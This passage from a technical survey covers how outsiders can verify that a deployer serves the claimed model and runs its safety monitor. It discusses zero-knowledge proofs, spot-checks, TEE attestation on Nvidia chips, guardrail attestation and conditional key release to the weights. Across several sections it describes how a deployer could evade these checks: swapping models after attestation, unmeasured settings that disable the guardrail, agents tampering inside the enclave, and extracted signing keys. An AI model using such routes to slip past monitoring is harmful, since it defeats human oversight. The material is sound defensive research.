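Sumcheck needs exact arithmetic, but commercial services use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding makes honest runs differ. Anthropic and Solberg both replace the model with an integer version in which every rounding step has one correct result. The proof therefore applies only to the integer version and does not cover answers from the floating-point original.

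The two versions disagree fairly often. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most probable token as the usual 16-bit version at 86.3% of positions, compared with 95.5% for an ordinary 8-bit copy. FlashProve's version of Llama 4 Maverick differed from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If each token had a 93% chance of matching, independently of the rest, a 100-token answer would match in full less than once in a thousand times. Consistent with this, Ticong reports that none of 192 stored floating-point replies matched the integer model's first choice at every position. An honest deployer who served the usual version could not have proved any of them under the exact rule.

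The deployer can avoid the mismatch by serving the integer version. Solberg wrote software to do this. It generated text slightly faster than the 8-bit version for a single customer, but at 79% of the 8-bit version's speed for 32 customers at once. The integer version scored 81.8% on the MMLU exam, against 83.2% for the 16-bit model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 88.0%, against 88.6%.

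A model's behaviour can change even when its exam score barely does. The integer version of Qwen3-32B scored only 1.7 points lower than the 16-bit version on GSM8K, but it began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the 16-bit version. Solberg did not measure how often the integer versions refuse harmful requests. A regulator who relied on these proofs would need the developer to repeat its safety tests on the integer version, because the proofs identify that version.

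The other way to deal with the mismatch is FlashProve's looser rule, which accepts some tokens other than the model's top-ranked one. It would pass more floating-point replies that did come from the model, but presumably also more replies from closely related models.

### Checking a random part of the work

A verifier can save most of the cost by checking only some of the calculation. If a fraction s of the work is wrong, and the verifier checks k randomly chosen pieces, the chance of finding at least one error is

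1 − (1 − s)^k

If a verifier checks 20 randomly chosen pieces of the calculation, its chance of finding at least one wrong piece is above 99.999% when half the pieces are wrong, 88% when a tenth are wrong, and only 18% when a hundredth are wrong. The deployer must commit to the whole calculation before it learns which pieces the verifier will check. Otherwise, it could do only those pieces correctly.

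Anchuri and colleagues apply this idea to the model's activations, all of which the deployer puts into a Merkle tree. The verifier picks one number in the output and checks that it follows from the committed weights and the activations that feed into it. For example, if activations of 2 and 3 feed in with weights of 0.5 and 1, the result before any further processing should be 4. The verifier then picks one of those activations at random, checks it in the same way, and continues back to the prompt. Checking scattered activations worked less well in their experiments, because a substitute model's errors typically showed up only in the later layers.

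This reduces the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds. In tests on Llama-2-7B and an image classifier, the method caught every substitute that behaved very differently from the claimed model, and several attempts to forge a convincing record failed. But its security depends on those experiments and on a conjecture that forgery is hard. The basic guarantee covers only substitutes whose outputs differ substantially, not a lightly retrained copy with weaker refusals. The openings also reveal activations and weights.

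*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) combines spot-checks with zero-knowledge proofs and leaves the floating-point model unchanged. Song is an independent researcher, and the work has not been peer reviewed. The service records its calculations as it runs, and a background program later proves a random selection of them. The program checks each selected block using the service's actual inputs and allows for rounding in that one step, so small differences do not build up from layer to layer. The check raised no false alarms on 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix calculation from five models.

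Song's default for publicly checkable proofs is 315 samples, in three groups of 105. It needs this many because the prover derives the selection from a hash and can try again if the selection would expose an error. If half the work were wrong, about one attempt in a million would escape detection with 20 samples, and a computer can make a million attempts quickly. With 105 samples, the chance per attempt is 2^−105, so even after 2^64 attempts the total chance for each group is about 2^−41.

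At these defaults, the system accepts an answer in which just under half the work is wrong. Song argues that the system still catches the usual forms of substitution, because sending a whole request to a cheaper model makes every block wrong. Lowering the tolerance to a tenth would take 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times the work.

The same tolerance applies separately to the choice of tokens, where it is harder to defend. If a deployer let a 4-bit copy write the answer and then ran the genuine model over the text, the calculations would be correct, but perhaps 8% of the tokens would break the rule for choosing them, based on the mismatch rate that Karvonen and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B. The default settings would apparently accept that answer.

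Song has not yet shown that the system works at commercial scale. The main complete proof was for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and took 450 seconds on a graphics chip. The trials on larger models used a reduced development setting or made the weights public.

### A second commitment for the monitor

If G is itself a language model, such as Llama Guard 3, the company could commit to its weights too. It would then prove both that M produced this answer to this prompt and that G classified the same prompt and answer as safe. Song excludes outside classifiers from the first version of FlashProve-Next but suggests covering them this way, with a separate commitment. At Sable's rate of about 0.7 picoseconds per weight per token, proving an eight-billion-weight guardrail over 4,096 tokens would take roughly 23 seconds, a quarter of the time for the 32-billion-weight model.

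The commitment would have to include G's instructions and the score at which it blocks an answer, since a company could otherwise run the genuine G and ignore its result. Blocked answers need a proof as well, and a zero-knowledge proof would let the company show that M's answer failed G's check without revealing the answer to the customer.

Some monitors fit this scheme badly. A guardrail that searches the web depends on pages outside the calculation. A proof can show that G used a certain page, but not that the page was accurate or that the search was fair. If the monitor only keeps a log, the company can prove that an entry matches an answer, but it can still delete the entry later.

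The proofs also cover only the answers for which someone demands them. Solberg points out that a deployer can always decline to respond, so it could refuse requests until a client's random number produced a seed it wanted. Clients can detect this by counting refusals, but counting doesn't help if the deployer agrees with certain customers to answer without proofs.

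## How does trusted hardware show what software is running, and how far can it be relied on?

Some processors can isolate a program from the owner of the machine and produce a signed report of the software they loaded. A well-configured system runs only a few per cent slower, whereas mathematical proofs of a computation take tens of times as much chip time as the computation itself. The report identifies the software at launch, so the verifier still has to know what that software can do afterwards. The report's reliability also depends on the manufacturer's keys and firmware. The guarantees do not hold against someone who opens up the chip, which matters when the company under suspicion owns the machine.

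### How the hardware identifies software

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from its administrators. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how the hardware encrypts the program's memory with keys that the operating system never holds, detects tampering with that memory, and signs a record of the software it loaded. Cloud customers use TEEs mainly to keep data secret, but a verifier who suspects model substitution is more interested in the signed record.

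Intel's SGX isolates a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV isolate a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found in *Confidential LLM Inference* that TDX was considerably easier to use than SGX for complex programs. But the verifier must then trust everything inside the virtual machine, which means examining far more code.

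The signed record is a hash of the software, known as a measurement. When software loads in stages, many systems build up the measurement one component at a time:

m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(component))

Here H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Suppose the machine loads its firmware, then an operating system, then the program that runs the model. A change to any of these, or to their order, gives a different final value. Software can add to the record but can't erase it without a restart.

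The hardware signs the measurement with a secret key. Certificates, which are signed statements about who or what holds a key, link that key to a genuine chip. The verifier follows the certificates back to the manufacturer's root key, which it already has a trusted copy of. This process, called remote attestation, lets someone in another country check the measurement without relying on the machine's owner to report it honestly.

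The verifier also needs to know what the measurement should be. If the source code is public, the verifier can compile it and calculate the hash, provided that compiling it always produces an identical file. If the company keeps the code secret, an auditor can inspect it and publish the approved value.

### A worked check

Suppose the company from the earlier example runs M and G in a confidential virtual machine, meaning one inside a TEE. The company's published server program hashes the weights as it loads them. When the program starts, it creates a public key and a matching secret key that never leaves the TEE.

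1. The verifier picks a new random number and sends it to the company.
2. The server program asks the hardware for a report containing the random number, the hash of the weights and the public key.
3. The hardware adds the measurement of the software and signs the report.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates, then compares the contents of the report with what it expects.
5. If everything matches, the verifier encrypts its prompt so that only the holder of the secret key can read it.

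| Part of the report | Value | What the verifier compares it with | What a mismatch would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | c41e… | The hash calculated from the published code | Different server software |
| Hash of the weights | 9b07… | The developer's published hash of M | A different or altered model |
| Random number | 52d8… | The number the verifier has just sent | An old report |
| Public key | e63a… | The key that protects the connection | A different machine at the other end |

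The random number prevents the company from reusing a report. Without it, the company could record a valid report on Monday, load the smaller model N on Tuesday and keep sending customers Monday's report. The exchange that Cai and colleagues describe includes a hash of the weights in the report but no fresh random number, so anyone deploying it would need to add one.

A company could keep one genuine machine to produce reports and use another to answer customers. If customers encrypt their prompts with the public key from the report, the second machine can't read them.

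The hardware usually does not hash the weights, because they load after launch. The verifier relies on the server program to hash them correctly, and the measurement identifies that program. Alternatively, the company could write the hash of M's weights into the program and have it load only weights that match. The measurement alone would then identify the model.

### Changes after launch

A launch measurement stays the same however the software behaves later. If an attacker takes over the server program through a bug an hour after launch, the next report will still contain c41e…. The same is true if the program reads a settings file that switches off G, accepts commands from an administrator, or forwards prompts to a model elsewhere. A verifier could have overlooked any of these features in the published code.

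The verifier therefore has to work out what the measured code allows. The safest server program has no remote login, accepts no outside settings that affect M or G, and adds anything it loads later to the record. Apple's Private Cloud Compute leaves out remote logins for this reason. Ruling out every such way to change what runs is a large job when the TEE contains a whole operating system.

The machine's owner also controls the power, the network and the disks. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), the guarantees for both processors and AI chips don't cover availability, so the owner can stop the protected program at any time. The owner can also block the records that a monitor sends to an outside log. The company could limit the damage by having the server program withhold each answer until the log's operator confirms that the entry has arrived.

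### Protection on Nvidia chips

Confidential computing is the commercial use of TEEs to protect running programs and the data they use. Most AI services run their models on separate graphics chips, so a TEE on the main processor alone is not enough. Nvidia extended the protection to its graphics chips with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

Nvidia publishes few details of the design, so Gu and colleagues reconstructed it from patents, the open parts of Nvidia's software and their own experiments. To provide this protection, the chip needs a confidential virtual machine on the host computer. The virtual machine holds the prompts and weights before they go to the chip, and has full control over the chip's configuration.

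The design treats the connection between the processor and the chip as hostile. The virtual machine encrypts data and places it in ordinary shared memory. The chip then fetches the data and decrypts it inside its own protected memory. At startup, the two sides agree on a master secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic.

A firewall on the chip keeps the host out of the protected memory and most of the control settings. Gu and colleagues tested it by reading about 4.2 million addresses on an H100. With the protection off, 7.94% returned a nonzero value, compared with 0.02% (1,042 addresses) with it on. Nvidia does not document what those 1,042 addresses do.

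Each chip can also produce its own attestation report. Nvidia burns a unique secret key into every chip during manufacture. When the chip starts, it combines this secret with hashes of its firmware to derive the key that it uses to sign reports. A program in the virtual machine then checks a chain of five certificates and asks an Nvidia service whether any of them has been revoked. The program also compares the measurements in the report with a signed list of allowed values from Nvidia.

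Those measurements cover the chip's firmware and configuration, not the AI model, so an H100 running N would give the same values as one running M. A remote verifier therefore also needs the processor's report, which identifies the software in the virtual machine, including the program that hashes the weights. The chip's report shows that the virtual machine is using a genuine chip in its protected mode.

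Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia encrypts most of the commands and data that cross the connection. But some information about the commands remained exposed, and they concluded that a hostile host might in some cases interfere with operations. They could not assess the route that carries most AI work, because Nvidia keeps that software closed. They reported their findings to Nvidia as weaknesses in the design and did not claim to have swapped a model.

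### From Hopper to Blackwell

The largest models need several chips, but Chrapek and colleagues note that the direct links between Hopper H100s are unprotected, so confidential traffic between chips has to go through the host. Yin and Wang (2026) report in *The Serialized Bridge* that Nvidia's other solution for Hopper is to give one customer a whole group of connected chips and treat the links among them as private.

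Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts the links between chips. A server can also divide its chips into groups of one, two, four or eight and assign the groups to different customers. Yin and Wang measured a transfer rate of 510 gigabytes a second between two Blackwell B300 chips inside one confidential virtual machine.

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell also encrypts the chip's own memory. Chrapek and colleagues write that it does, but they could not rent a Blackwell chip with the protection enabled. Asad and Grunseid agree, though they did not test any security property. Yin and Wang write that a firewall protects the memory and that Nvidia does not encrypt it, but they cite Gu and colleagues, who studied the H100. The difference would matter mainly if an attacker could probe memory sealed inside the chip's package, and the guarantees do not cover that attack.

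Yin and Wang also found a gap in attestation on Blackwell servers with several chips. A program on the host, called Fabric Manager, sets up the switches that connect the chips. A customer can verify the virtual machine, the chips and their protected mode, and can see whether the links are healthy. But the customer can't verify which version of Fabric Manager is running, how the host has configured it, or where the switches send traffic.

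A company using one chip avoids this gap, but a large model may not fit on one. Llama 3.1 405B has 810 gigabytes of weights, too much for two B300s with 288 gigabytes of memory each, so the company would need a group of four. The verifier would then have to trust Fabric Manager, the link-management software running on the company's own host. Yin and Wang do not describe an attack that exploits this, and encryption on the links should limit what a dishonest host could learn by misrouting traffic. They suggest moving Fabric Manager into a virtual machine that customers can attest, and signing the switches' routing settings.

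### How much speed the protection costs

Published overheads range from almost nothing to more than a third of throughput, the number of tokens a system generates per second.

| Measured by | Chip | Conditions | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | H100 | 64 requests at once | 2.88% |
| Cai and colleagues | H100 | One request at a time | 15.38% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama 2 7B, various loads | 4.4% to 7.5% |
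| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | One chip, standard software | 34% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | One chip, adapted software, various loads | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Four chips, well configured | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Eight chips, well configured | About 3% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | One chip, standard software, four models | 13.0% to 27.6% |

Most of this variation comes from software. In Yin and Wang's tests, the B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed with the protection on. The delays occur when the processor and the chip communicate. Asad and Grunseid found that each batch of instructions to a B200 took about 12 microseconds longer to send. vLLM sent about 185 batches for each step of generating text, which adds 2.2 milliseconds, close to the slowdown they measured, from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds per step.

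Such fixed delays matter less when a chip works on many requests at once, which would explain the gap between Cai and colleagues' two results. Software can also combine the instructions into fewer batches. Some settings that normally speed up a model slow it down in protected mode. Yin and Wang reduced the performance loss for one model from 21% to 9% by changing one setting in vLLM. They also cut the time to load a 120-billion-weight model from 287 seconds to 8.4 seconds by rewriting the loading software.

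Both Blackwell studies come from companies that work on confidential AI. Yin and Wang's is from Phala, and Asad and Grunseid's is from Confidential.ai. Yin and Wang had the B300 for a limited time and ran most of their tests once. Asad and Grunseid repeated their main comparison five times, but did not measure how long attestation takes. They also found that training on eight protected chips was 10% to 13% slower.

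If the company needed 100 chips without protection, a 3% loss of throughput would raise that to about 103, and a 39% loss to about 164. The larger increase might lead a deployer to abandon the protection. Even with a 39% loss, the protection would take far less computing power than proving every answer mathematically.

### Is hardware the only strong guarantee?

Cai and colleagues call TEEs "the most robust solution" to model substitution, after finding weaknesses in tests of outputs and log probabilities. Attestation avoids these weaknesses because the verifier does not have to infer the model from its answers. It also does not depend on sampling, so a customer who encrypts every prompt with a key from a valid report gets the same assurance for each one, even if the company wants to divert only one request in 10,000.

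Chrapek and colleagues go further, calling TEEs the "only viable method" of protecting a language model in use. They rejected watermarks and similar techniques, which mostly detect theft afterwards, and methods of computing on encrypted data, which can be 10,000 times slower. But they were asking how to protect models and data from a cloud company, and they did not consider zero-knowledge proofs.

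Deployers can now prove mathematically that an answer came from a particular large model, so hardware is no longer the only strong guarantee of a model's identity. *IMMACULATE* (2026) presents an audit method, also based on verifiable computation, that does not need an integer version of the model, and claims that the method adds little overhead. Hardware still has a practical advantage for a busy service, because it can cover every request without changing the model or producing a separate proof for each answer.

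### Relying on the manufacturer

The main objection, which Cai and colleagues acknowledge, is that attestation moves trust from the deployer to the manufacturer. Nvidia designs the chip, signs its firmware and issues its certificates. It also publishes the list of allowed measurements and runs the service that reports revoked certificates. An error in any of these, or a government order to the company, could make false reports look valid. Outsiders can't read most of the firmware to check it.

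A verifier must also trust the maker of the main processor, usually Intel or AMD. Gu and colleagues cite twelve studies that found security flaws in those companies' confidential virtual machines. They conclude that breaking into the virtual machine effectively undermines the AI chip's protection too, because the virtual machine controls the chip.

Many AI chips lack the feature. Chrapek and colleagues report that Nvidia does not support it on the A100, the generation before the H100, or on its less powerful chips. In 2025 they found that only Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud had H100s in full commercial use with the protection enabled. Even an honest company that uses only A100s can't produce a chip report, so a missing report is not evidence of substitution.

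Smaller models can run in a TEE on the main processor, without an AI chip. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B this way on Intel processors, and the TEE reduced throughput by 5% to 11%. At light loads, this was cheaper than renting a protected H100. The 70-billion-weight version needed two processors and missed their target of one word every 200 milliseconds. Main processors could therefore be enough for a small guardrail, but not for the largest models.

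### When the suspect owns the machine

Cloud customers use TEEs to protect themselves from the company that owns the computer. That company would damage its reputation by breaking into a customer's program, and would usually gain little. With model substitution, the deployer may own the computer, write the software and have a reason to falsify the report. It can also tamper with the machine in private for as long as it likes.

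Manufacturers anticipated a hostile owner to some extent. According to Gu and colleagues, the design assumes that an attacker may control the host's operating system and firmware, watch and alter traffic to the AI chip, install different firmware on it, or remove it from the computer. It does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its internal connections. Gu and colleagues list known flaws of confidential virtual machines, including work in which researchers with physical access to a machine broke attestation guarantees.

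How serious this is depends on the deployer's motive. Opening a modern chip is difficult and could easily destroy it, and Chrapek and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $30,000. A company that wants to save a little on each answer has safer ways to cut costs, but one with a strong reason to escape monitoring might accept the expense. It would also spread the expense of one successful attack over many answers, because someone who extracts a signing key could use it to sign false reports for other machines.

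A verifier can look for a key that is used for more answers than one server could produce. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, a server with eight protected chips generated up to 5,717 tokens a second, or about 965,000 answers of 512 tokens a day. If a service gave ten million such answers a day and every report appeared to come from the same server, that would suggest the key was being misused. Customers would have to pool their reports to notice this, and the method would not help against a company that misused a key for only 100 requests a day.

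Attestation still helps against an owner who lacks the skill or will to attack the hardware. With attestation, swapping the model requires specialists, equipment and a willingness to forge evidence, whereas an employee could otherwise do it by editing a settings file. But an attestation report is not sufficient proof of what is running if the owner is well funded and determined to escape monitoring.

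### Revocation, updates and custody

If a manufacturer learns that someone has extracted a chip's key, it can revoke the certificate, and verifiers will then reject reports signed with that key. The verifier should check for revoked certificates directly and treat a missing reply as a failure, because the machine's owner can block its network traffic. But a deployer who extracted a key from its own chip would have no reason to report it, and reports signed before the manufacturer found out would have looked valid at the time.

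Firmware updates can repair some flaws. The deployer controls when to install them, but the report contains measurements of the firmware, so a verifier can reject reports from old versions. This also prevents the deployer from returning unnoticed to an older version that the manufacturer once signed. The verifier must keep its list of acceptable versions current and decide how long to give honest deployers to install each update. Software may not be able to repair a flaw in the silicon.

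To detect physical attacks, an inspector could seal the server in a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows visible damage if anyone opens it, and return to examine the seal. Some security devices erase their keys when someone opens the case. AI servers would be harder to seal than these devices because they need power, cooling and frequent repairs, and technicians would have to open them under supervision. If the inspector checked the seal only once a year, a break-in could also go undiscovered for months.

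A third party could also host the machines. The deployer would control its software remotely, as Chrapek and colleagues did when they rented a protected H100 from Azure, and would have no physical access to the hardware. The host could publish its chips' certificates, which are unique to each chip, to show that a report came from a chip in its building. The deployer would then need the host's help for a physical attack. This separation would be hardest for companies such as Microsoft and Google, which offer AI services from their own data centres.

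## Can a deployer prove that the monitor ran on a given answer?

A deployer can prove that the monitor ran on a given answer if the monitor is part of a program that a verifier can inspect and the program runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The hardware signs a report that ties the program to one request and one answer, which took about a tenth of a second in the most complete published test. The report doesn't show that the monitor's verdict was right, and it doesn't identify the model if the model runs somewhere else. A developer with secret weights can also withhold their decryption key from any machine that lacks the monitor, but no developer appears to do this yet.

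### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues designed Proof-of-Guardrail for a company that claims to run a public guardrail around a private agent. The company wants to keep the agent's instructions secret, and the user wants proof that the guardrail is running. The design puts the guardrail and the agent inside a TEE but measures only the public part, a wrapper program f that contains the guardrail g and its settings.

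1. The TEE loads f and records its measurement, m.
2. The company loads its private agent, A, into the running program. This doesn't change m.
3. A user sends a request, x. The program f passes the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs through g, and arrives at an answer, r.
4. The program calculates d = Hash(x, r) and asks the hardware for a signed report containing m and d.
5. The user checks the signature, works out from the published code what m should be, hashes the request and the answer, and compares the results with the report.

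The measurement shows that f calculated d, and anyone can check in f's code that it calculates d only for answers that have passed through g. Jin and colleagues tested the checks by making three kinds of change.

| What the company alters | Check that fails | Times detected |
|---|---|---|
| A line of the guardrail's code | The measurement differs from that of the published code | 10 out of 10 |
| A byte of the signed report | The signature is invalid | 100 out of 100 |
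| The answer, after the hardware has signed | The hash of the request and answer differs from d | 100 out of 100 |

These trials show that the software works as designed, but not how well it would resist a skilled attacker looking for a flaw in f.

Including the request in the hash prevents a genuine report from being reused with a different question. Jin and colleagues also ran a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, in which a user asked whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token and requested proof with the answer. That version hashed only the answer, so a genuine report for "Yes, that is safe" would pass verification with any question, including one for which the guardrail would have blocked that answer.

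### What the proof costs

Running inside the TEE added between 25% and 38% to the time each step took.

| Step | Ordinary machine | Inside the TEE | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Writing an answer in the safety test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Fact check using web searches | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Writing an answer in the fact-checking test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

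Jin and colleagues attribute the delay to encryption and to the extra software that carries network traffic in and out of the TEE. The times varied widely between requests, so the percentages are approximate. Producing a report took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took the user 5 milliseconds.

The protected machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the cheap ordinary machine that Jin and colleagues used for comparison, or about $4.36 more a day. It needed more memory because it had to keep the whole guardrail and its small operating system loaded. A busy company would already be paying for larger machines, so its costs would probably rise by a much smaller factor.

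At 98 milliseconds each, reports for the invented company's million daily answers would take 27 hours to produce one after another. The company could spread the work over several machines. It could also create a signing key inside the TEE, attest to that key once, and sign each answer with it, which takes far less time.

### Models outside the protected machine

The proof didn't identify the agent's model, because the model ran on an outside service. The guardrail had a similar gap. Its code ran inside the TEE but sent the text to Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, which passes requests to other companies' machines. The proof therefore shows that the guardrail code requested a verdict and how it handled the reply, but the user still has to trust the outside service to have run Llama Guard 3.

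The company could close both gaps by running M and G on attested hardware, though this would be harder if M is so large that it needs several chips.

The user must also trust Amazon, because Jin and colleagues rented the machine from Amazon's cloud service, which measures the program and signs the report. The advantage of renting is that the deployer has no physical access to the hardware.

### Valid proofs of wrong verdicts

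A guardrail can run exactly as promised and still miss harmful text. In Jin and colleagues' test on a set of real chat conversations, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe cases. At that rate, a service would let through about 46% of unsafe messages, each with a valid proof that the guardrail ran. Only 59% of the cases it flagged were unsafe. The fact checker caught 81% of the false statements.

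Because g is public, a dishonest company can make this worse by running a private copy and adjusting its agent until harmful answers pass. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while showing a genuine proof for every answer. A secret guardrail would be harder to exploit this way, but users would have to rely on an auditor to inspect it.

Jin and colleagues therefore say that nobody should advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. They suggest that verifiers insist on a guardrail that researchers have tested and recommend. That would help against a company that chooses a weak one, though even a recommended guardrail will miss some cases.

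### Flaws in the measured program

The agent is a particular risk because the company loads it after the hardware has measured f. If the agent can run commands inside the TEE, it might be able to interfere with the guardrail without changing m. In Jin and colleagues' system, the agent can reach a language model only through a local program that applies g. They also suggest letting the company load only text, such as instructions for the model. This would reduce the risk but exclude agents that need their own code.

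The company could also use settings that the measurement doesn't cover to stop G from blocking anything. In her post *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) says such incomplete measurement is perhaps the most likely way for these systems to fail. She notes that the security firm Trail of Bits found the same type of weakness when it audited WhatsApp's private AI system, where start-up options and feature switches could affect what the software did.

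A program can also be present in the measured software without running, so the verifier has to confirm from the code that f can't release an answer or request a report before G returns its verdict. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on protecting services that pass requests to language models, this requires audited source code that others can rebuild into the same program.

### Linking an answer to an audited model

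A regulator may also want to know that customers are using the model that passed the safety tests. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) links the tests to later answers through the model's hash. The auditor and the developer first check a report from a newly started TEE. The auditor then sends it encrypted test questions and the developer sends it encrypted weights, so neither sees the other's material. A program inside the TEE runs the tests and publishes a signed record containing the score and the hashes of the model and the tests.

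When the service opens to users, a program in a TEE downloads the audit record and hashes the model it has received. If the hash differs from the audited one, the program stops. Otherwise, each answer comes with a report that contains the hash of the model, the request, the answer and the audit score. Comparing the hashes also guards against honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

The protocol proves that an audit took place and what the score was, but the score may be poor. It also leaves a loophole for large models, because a developer may have a quantized copy audited and then deploy the original, with a signed record that the copy was made from it. Schnabl and colleagues regard the audit of the copy as a valid approximation, but a strict regulator would want an audit of the version that customers use.

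The prototype was slow because it ran on an ordinary processor. It generated 1.84 tokens a second with a quantized Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 202 for the full-precision model on a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as the graphics chip, but their own prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens give a ratio of about 48. The figure of 21.7 matches the $2.61 they paid on a processor without an enclave. Protected graphics chips should remove most of the extra cost.

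An audit of M alone provides no evidence about G. The auditor could test the two together and put both hashes in the record. Alternatively, the auditor could test G separately and publish how many unsafe cases it catches, so that a user who received a proof that G had run would also know how well G had performed in testing.

### Property attestation

Attestable audits are one use of property attestation, in which a TEE carries out a calculation and signs a statement about the result. Developers already publish model cards, short documents describing a model's training, intended use and test scores. But a model card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model matches the description, as Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity*.

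*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) proposed making such claims verifiable and added an "inference card", which ties an output to the model and input that produced it. A verifier can combine signed statements by matching their hashes. For example, one statement might show that the model with hash 9b07… scored 90% on a particular set of questions. A certificate from an outside body could confirm that this is an approved test, and an inference card could show that model 9b07… also wrote the answer the user received.

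Duddu and colleagues built *Laminator* for Intel's SGX. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to language models on Intel's TDX and an Nvidia H100. For a single answer, *PAL\*M*'s report contains hashes of the request, the model, the answer and the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens). It can also include the graphics chip's own report. In a longer conversation, the hardware also signs a hash of the earlier messages, because these affect the answer.

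They report that common operations took less than 11% longer than on a machine that already had TDX switched on, so this figure excludes the TEE's own overhead. Some work on training data was much slower. Calculating statistics for a large collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332 when the program read the data from disk and hashed each record as it went. Answering requests doesn't require this step.

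None of the eight operations that Chantasantitam and colleagues define involves a monitor, but they designed the system so that others could add new ones. The company could run both M and G in the TEE and have each report cover the following:

H(x), H(M), H(G), H(settings), H(v), H(r)

Here H is the hash function, x is the request, v is G's verdict and r is the answer the customer received. Such a report would be evidence of both identity and execution. If G blocked M's answer, r would be the refusal, and the report would still be valid.

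The company would also have to show that G and M received the same text. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) deals with a similar problem for public agencies that use a language model to help score funding applications. It proposes a record containing a hash of the original document, a hash of the cleaned-up text that the model received, the version of the scoring rules, and the result. An auditor with the original can repeat the cleaning and check whether the agency removed anything else. Recording what G and M each received would expose a company that gave G a harmless version of the request.

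### Withholding the key to the weights

Signed reports are useful only if someone checks them. A developer whose weights are secret can instead use conditional key release to ensure that the model runs only with the monitor. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes the mechanism.

1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the company the encrypted file. The key stays on a separate computer, the keyserver.
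2. The company starts the approved program in a TEE, and the program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one secret.
3. The program sends the keyserver a signed report containing its measurement and the temporary public key.
4. If the measurement is on the approved list, the keyserver encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key and sends it back.
5. The program uses its secret key to recover the key to the weights, then decrypts and loads them inside the TEE.

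If the approved list contains only programs that include G, a company that removes G changes the program's measurement and won't receive the key, so it can't use the encrypted file. Customers don't need to check anything for this to work.

The protection depends on who already has the weights.

| Situation | What withholding the key achieves |
|---|---|
| The company hosts another firm's closed model | M can't run on the company's machines without G |
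| M's weights are public | Nothing, because the company can download a readable copy |
| The company trained M itself | Nothing, unless an outsider controls the key and no readable copy remains |
| The company answers with a different model, N | Nothing, because N doesn't need the key |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways the company that trained M could remove readable copies of the weights. It can train the model inside a TEE from the start, or destroy the unencrypted weights as soon as it has encrypted them. They propose this to protect the most dangerous models from theft, but a developer could also use it to limit its own access, so that others don't have to trust it with the weights.

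Controlling the approved list matters as much as controlling the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the keyserver is an ordinary cloud service, an intruder who takes over the administrator's account can edit the policy and access the weights. A company that managed its own keyserver could likewise approve a version of the program without G. The developer or an independent body would therefore have to run the keyserver and approve every update to the measured program.

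If a flaw in the program or an attack on the hardware exposed the decrypted weights, the company could copy them and run M without G from then on. Revoking the chip's certificate would stop the keyserver from sending that chip more keys, but the company would still have the weights.

### Whether developers use it to enforce monitoring

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) comes closest to proposing this publicly. It describes a small trusted program that decrypts prompts and weights and passes them to the AI chips. A keyserver releases the keys only to a machine that has proved it is running this program. The stated aims are to protect the weights from theft and to keep users' data private. Anthropic also mentions, as a possible future feature, requiring "a signature from a safety classifier in order to run inference".

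With that feature, the trusted program would refuse any prompt that the classifier had not signed, so the rest of the software could change without creating a way around the classifier. Checking M's answers as well as its prompts would need a second step, in which the trusted program held each answer until a monitor approved it. But Anthropic described the whole project as early research and did not commit to building any of these features.

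Anthropic both trains and runs Claude, so a rule enforced by its own keyserver would mainly stop intruders and disobedient employees. The company also wrote that it was exploring designs in which other parties check the code and run independent keyservers. These designs were meant to strengthen confidentiality, but they could also let a regulator hold Anthropic to a promise about monitoring.

Commercial services have adopted the technology for privacy. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a service that runs the developer's models in confidential virtual machines. An Intel service checks the machines' reports before customers send any data. Gloria Z cites systems from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil in which the user's software checks a report before sending data. She argues that measured software could also enforce safety filters and logging without letting the operator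 read conversations. The software could pass flagged messages to a second protected system for a decision. This would weaken the objection that monitoring requires mass surveillance, though someone would still have to decide what the filters flag.

### Logs that reveal changes

If G only records requests, the company can run it on every answer and delete the entries later. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

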